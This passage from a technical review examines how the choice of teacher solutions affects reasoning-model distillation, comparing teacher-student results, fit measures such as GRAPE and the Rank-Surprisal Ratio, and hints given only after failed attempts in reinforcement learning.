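Li and colleagues also found a second crossover, which involved teacher size. In one pair of teachers, students below about 1 to 3 billion parameters did better with the smaller teacher, and larger students did better with the larger one. Other pairs gave less consistent results.

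*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Eleven teachers solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each of five students trained separately on each teacher's solutions. The table shows the students' average scores on four tests for five of the teachers, with each teacher's own score in the last column.

| Teacher | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B | Teacher's score |
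|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 | 72.7 |

The two largest students scored higher with DeepSeek-R1's solutions than with Qwen-3-8B's, while the other three scored about 5 points lower. The 14B student's gain of 2.5 points is less certain, because two of the four equally weighted tests are AIME contests with 30 questions each, and three more right answers in one contest would produce a gain of that size.

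If the reversal is real, it doesn't follow the students' scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest of the five students with most teachers, but its result went the same way as the strongest student's. The reversal does follow parameter count, but only because Llama has 8 billion parameters and the nearest Qwen model has 7 billion.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the value of a teacher's solutions depends heavily on the student, but their table better supports a ranking of teachers shared across students. Once the differences between the students' averages are removed, the teacher accounts for 92 percent of the remaining variation in the full table, and the interaction between teacher and student, including noise, accounts for 8 percent. Phi-4's solutions were the worst for every student. Solutions from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the smallest teacher, were within a point of the best for every student,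 so a developer could have used them for all five with little loss.

### Measuring the fit between solution and student

Training a student on every set of solutions takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which set will work using less. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) describes the usual test of these methods. Researchers score several training sets for one student, train the student on each, and check whether the scores correlate with the student's results.

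One simple measure is the probability the student assigns to a solution before training. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected solutions to each problem from several models and kept those with the highest probability under the student. The table compares average coding and mathematics scores from this method, called GRAPE, with scores from training on solutions by the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, or on three times as many solutions.

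| Student | GRAPE | Strongest teacher | Three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

GRAPE did best for all four students. As with tuned prompts, though, the only way to tell whether each student needed its own selection would be to train one student on another's.

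More familiar examples don't always help more. Students scored 4 to 7 points lower when they trained on solutions written by an already trained copy of themselves, which should look very familiar, than when they trained on the original dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of variety.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked for solutions that are surprising to a student but still within its reach. Their measure, the *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* (RSR), uses two numbers for each token. *Surprisal* is −log of the probability the student gave the token. *Rank* is the token's place when the student's possible next tokens are ordered by probability, starting from 1 for the most probable. For a solution x:

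RSR(x) = sum of min(rank, 100) over all tokens / sum of surprisal over all tokens

A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and the student learns little from it. One with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9, because it is improbable for the student but still one of its leading alternatives. If the probability is 0.0001 and the rank is 100 or worse, the ratio rises to about 10.9, because the token is far from what the student would normally produce.

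Across the 11 teachers, RSR's rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal alone and 0.65 for a quality score that ignores the student. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposed a measure based on gradients, the directions in which examples would push the student's parameters. That measure reached 0.59. Lowering RSR's cap on rank from 100 to 50 cuts its correlation to 0.70, so its lead depends partly on the cap.

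A high correlation doesn't show that RSR detects what is peculiar to each student, because the 11 teachers rank similarly for all five students. Correlations between pairs of students average 0.85, so another student's results would have predicted the best teachers about as well as RSR did. RSR's practical advantage is that it needs no training runs and works with only 200 solutions per teacher.

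Yang and colleagues also used RSR to choose among six teachers, and it selected Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students. That was the best choice for three of them, but Llama-3.1-8B would have scored 1.4 points higher with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen-2.5-3B would have scored 1.8 points higher with Nemotron-Super.

RSR did better at choosing individual solutions. For each problem, Yang and colleagues picked one of 33 candidates, three from each of 11 teachers. Students trained on the solutions with the lowest RSR scored 6 to 8 points higher than those trained on random picks. For four of the five students, these solutions also worked better than those of the best single teacher, though by 1.2 points at most. Picking the least surprising solution, much as GRAPE does, beat random picks by about 3 points for the 14B student and by 1.4 points or less for three others, and did slightly worse than random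 for the fifth. All these results are for mathematics, and RSR may behave differently on other subjects.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures fit by showing the student the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution and counting how often the student then reaches the right answer. On the same 1,000 solutions, Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters succeeded 71.0, 85.5 and 91.9 percent of the time.

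The solutions fell into a fragile group and a robust one. The smallest student completed 48 percent of attempts on the fragile group and 94 percent on the robust group, while the largest completed 85 and 99 percent. Both groups became easier with size, but the robust group remained the easier one. These completion rates don't show which group would teach a student more, because a student may already know how to solve the problems it finishes easily.

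### Hints only after failure

A student can also learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, it tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If every attempt fails, it has no success to learn from. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) then added a hint and let the student try again. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, with instructions to suggest an approach without giving the calculations. When a hinted attempt succeeded, training made the student more likely to produce that solution without the hint.

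The student was Qwen-2.5-Math-7B. The table shows its average score on seven mathematics tests, all taken without hints.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4 |
| Imitating the human solutions | 40.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 49.3 |
| Hints when every attempt failed | 51.0 |
| Hints when fewer than a quarter succeeded | 50.5 |
| Hints always | 41.0 |

Giving hints on every problem removed most of the benefit of training. Nath and colleagues argue that these hints kept the student from learning to reason unaided. Another possible cause is the training method, which has to correct for the difference between solving a problem with a hint and without one. Some versions of that correction made training unstable, and training relies on it far more when every problem comes with a hint.

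The mathematical argument for selective hints depends on a condition that the proof doesn't establish. Under its equations, hinting on every problem does worse only if hinted attempts lower the expected improvement on problems the student can sometimes solve alone. The case against constant hints therefore rests on the experiment.

The advantage of selective hints over none is much smaller, at 1.7 points. When the researchers doubled the permitted length of input and output, this advantage was 0.3 points for the 7B model and 3.4 for a 32B model. More than half of the 32B model's advantage came from one AIME contest. The researchers compared the three rules for giving hints only on the 7B model, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak and strong students need different rules. But the best rule adapts to the student, because a stronger student fails completely on fewer problems and so receives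 fewer hints.

### Why reading doesn't predict learning

On 10,000 training problems, this model found correct answers more often with the same kind of hint than without it. A tester who scored hints by that immediate gain would have recommended giving them every time, but doing so led to far worse results once the hints were gone. Human learners are also often tested some time after they receive guidance.

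Training on an example also changes how a model answers other problems. A model that reads a long solution can use the result and answer briefly, but one trained on thousands of long solutions starts writing long answers itself, even to easy arithmetic. This may explain why longer reasoning tended to help weak models in Roytburg and colleagues' reading experiment, while small students learned more from short solutions. The weak models were reading work that a stronger model had already done correctly, whereas the students had to produce every step themselves.

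The value of a training example also depends on what the developer does next. Luo and colleagues trained some small students on long solutions, then used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored below its baseline after 128,000 examples, so the examples would have seemed harmful at that stage. After reinforcement learning, it finished 13 percent above the baseline. With only 8,000 examples, the damage persisted even after reinforcement learning.
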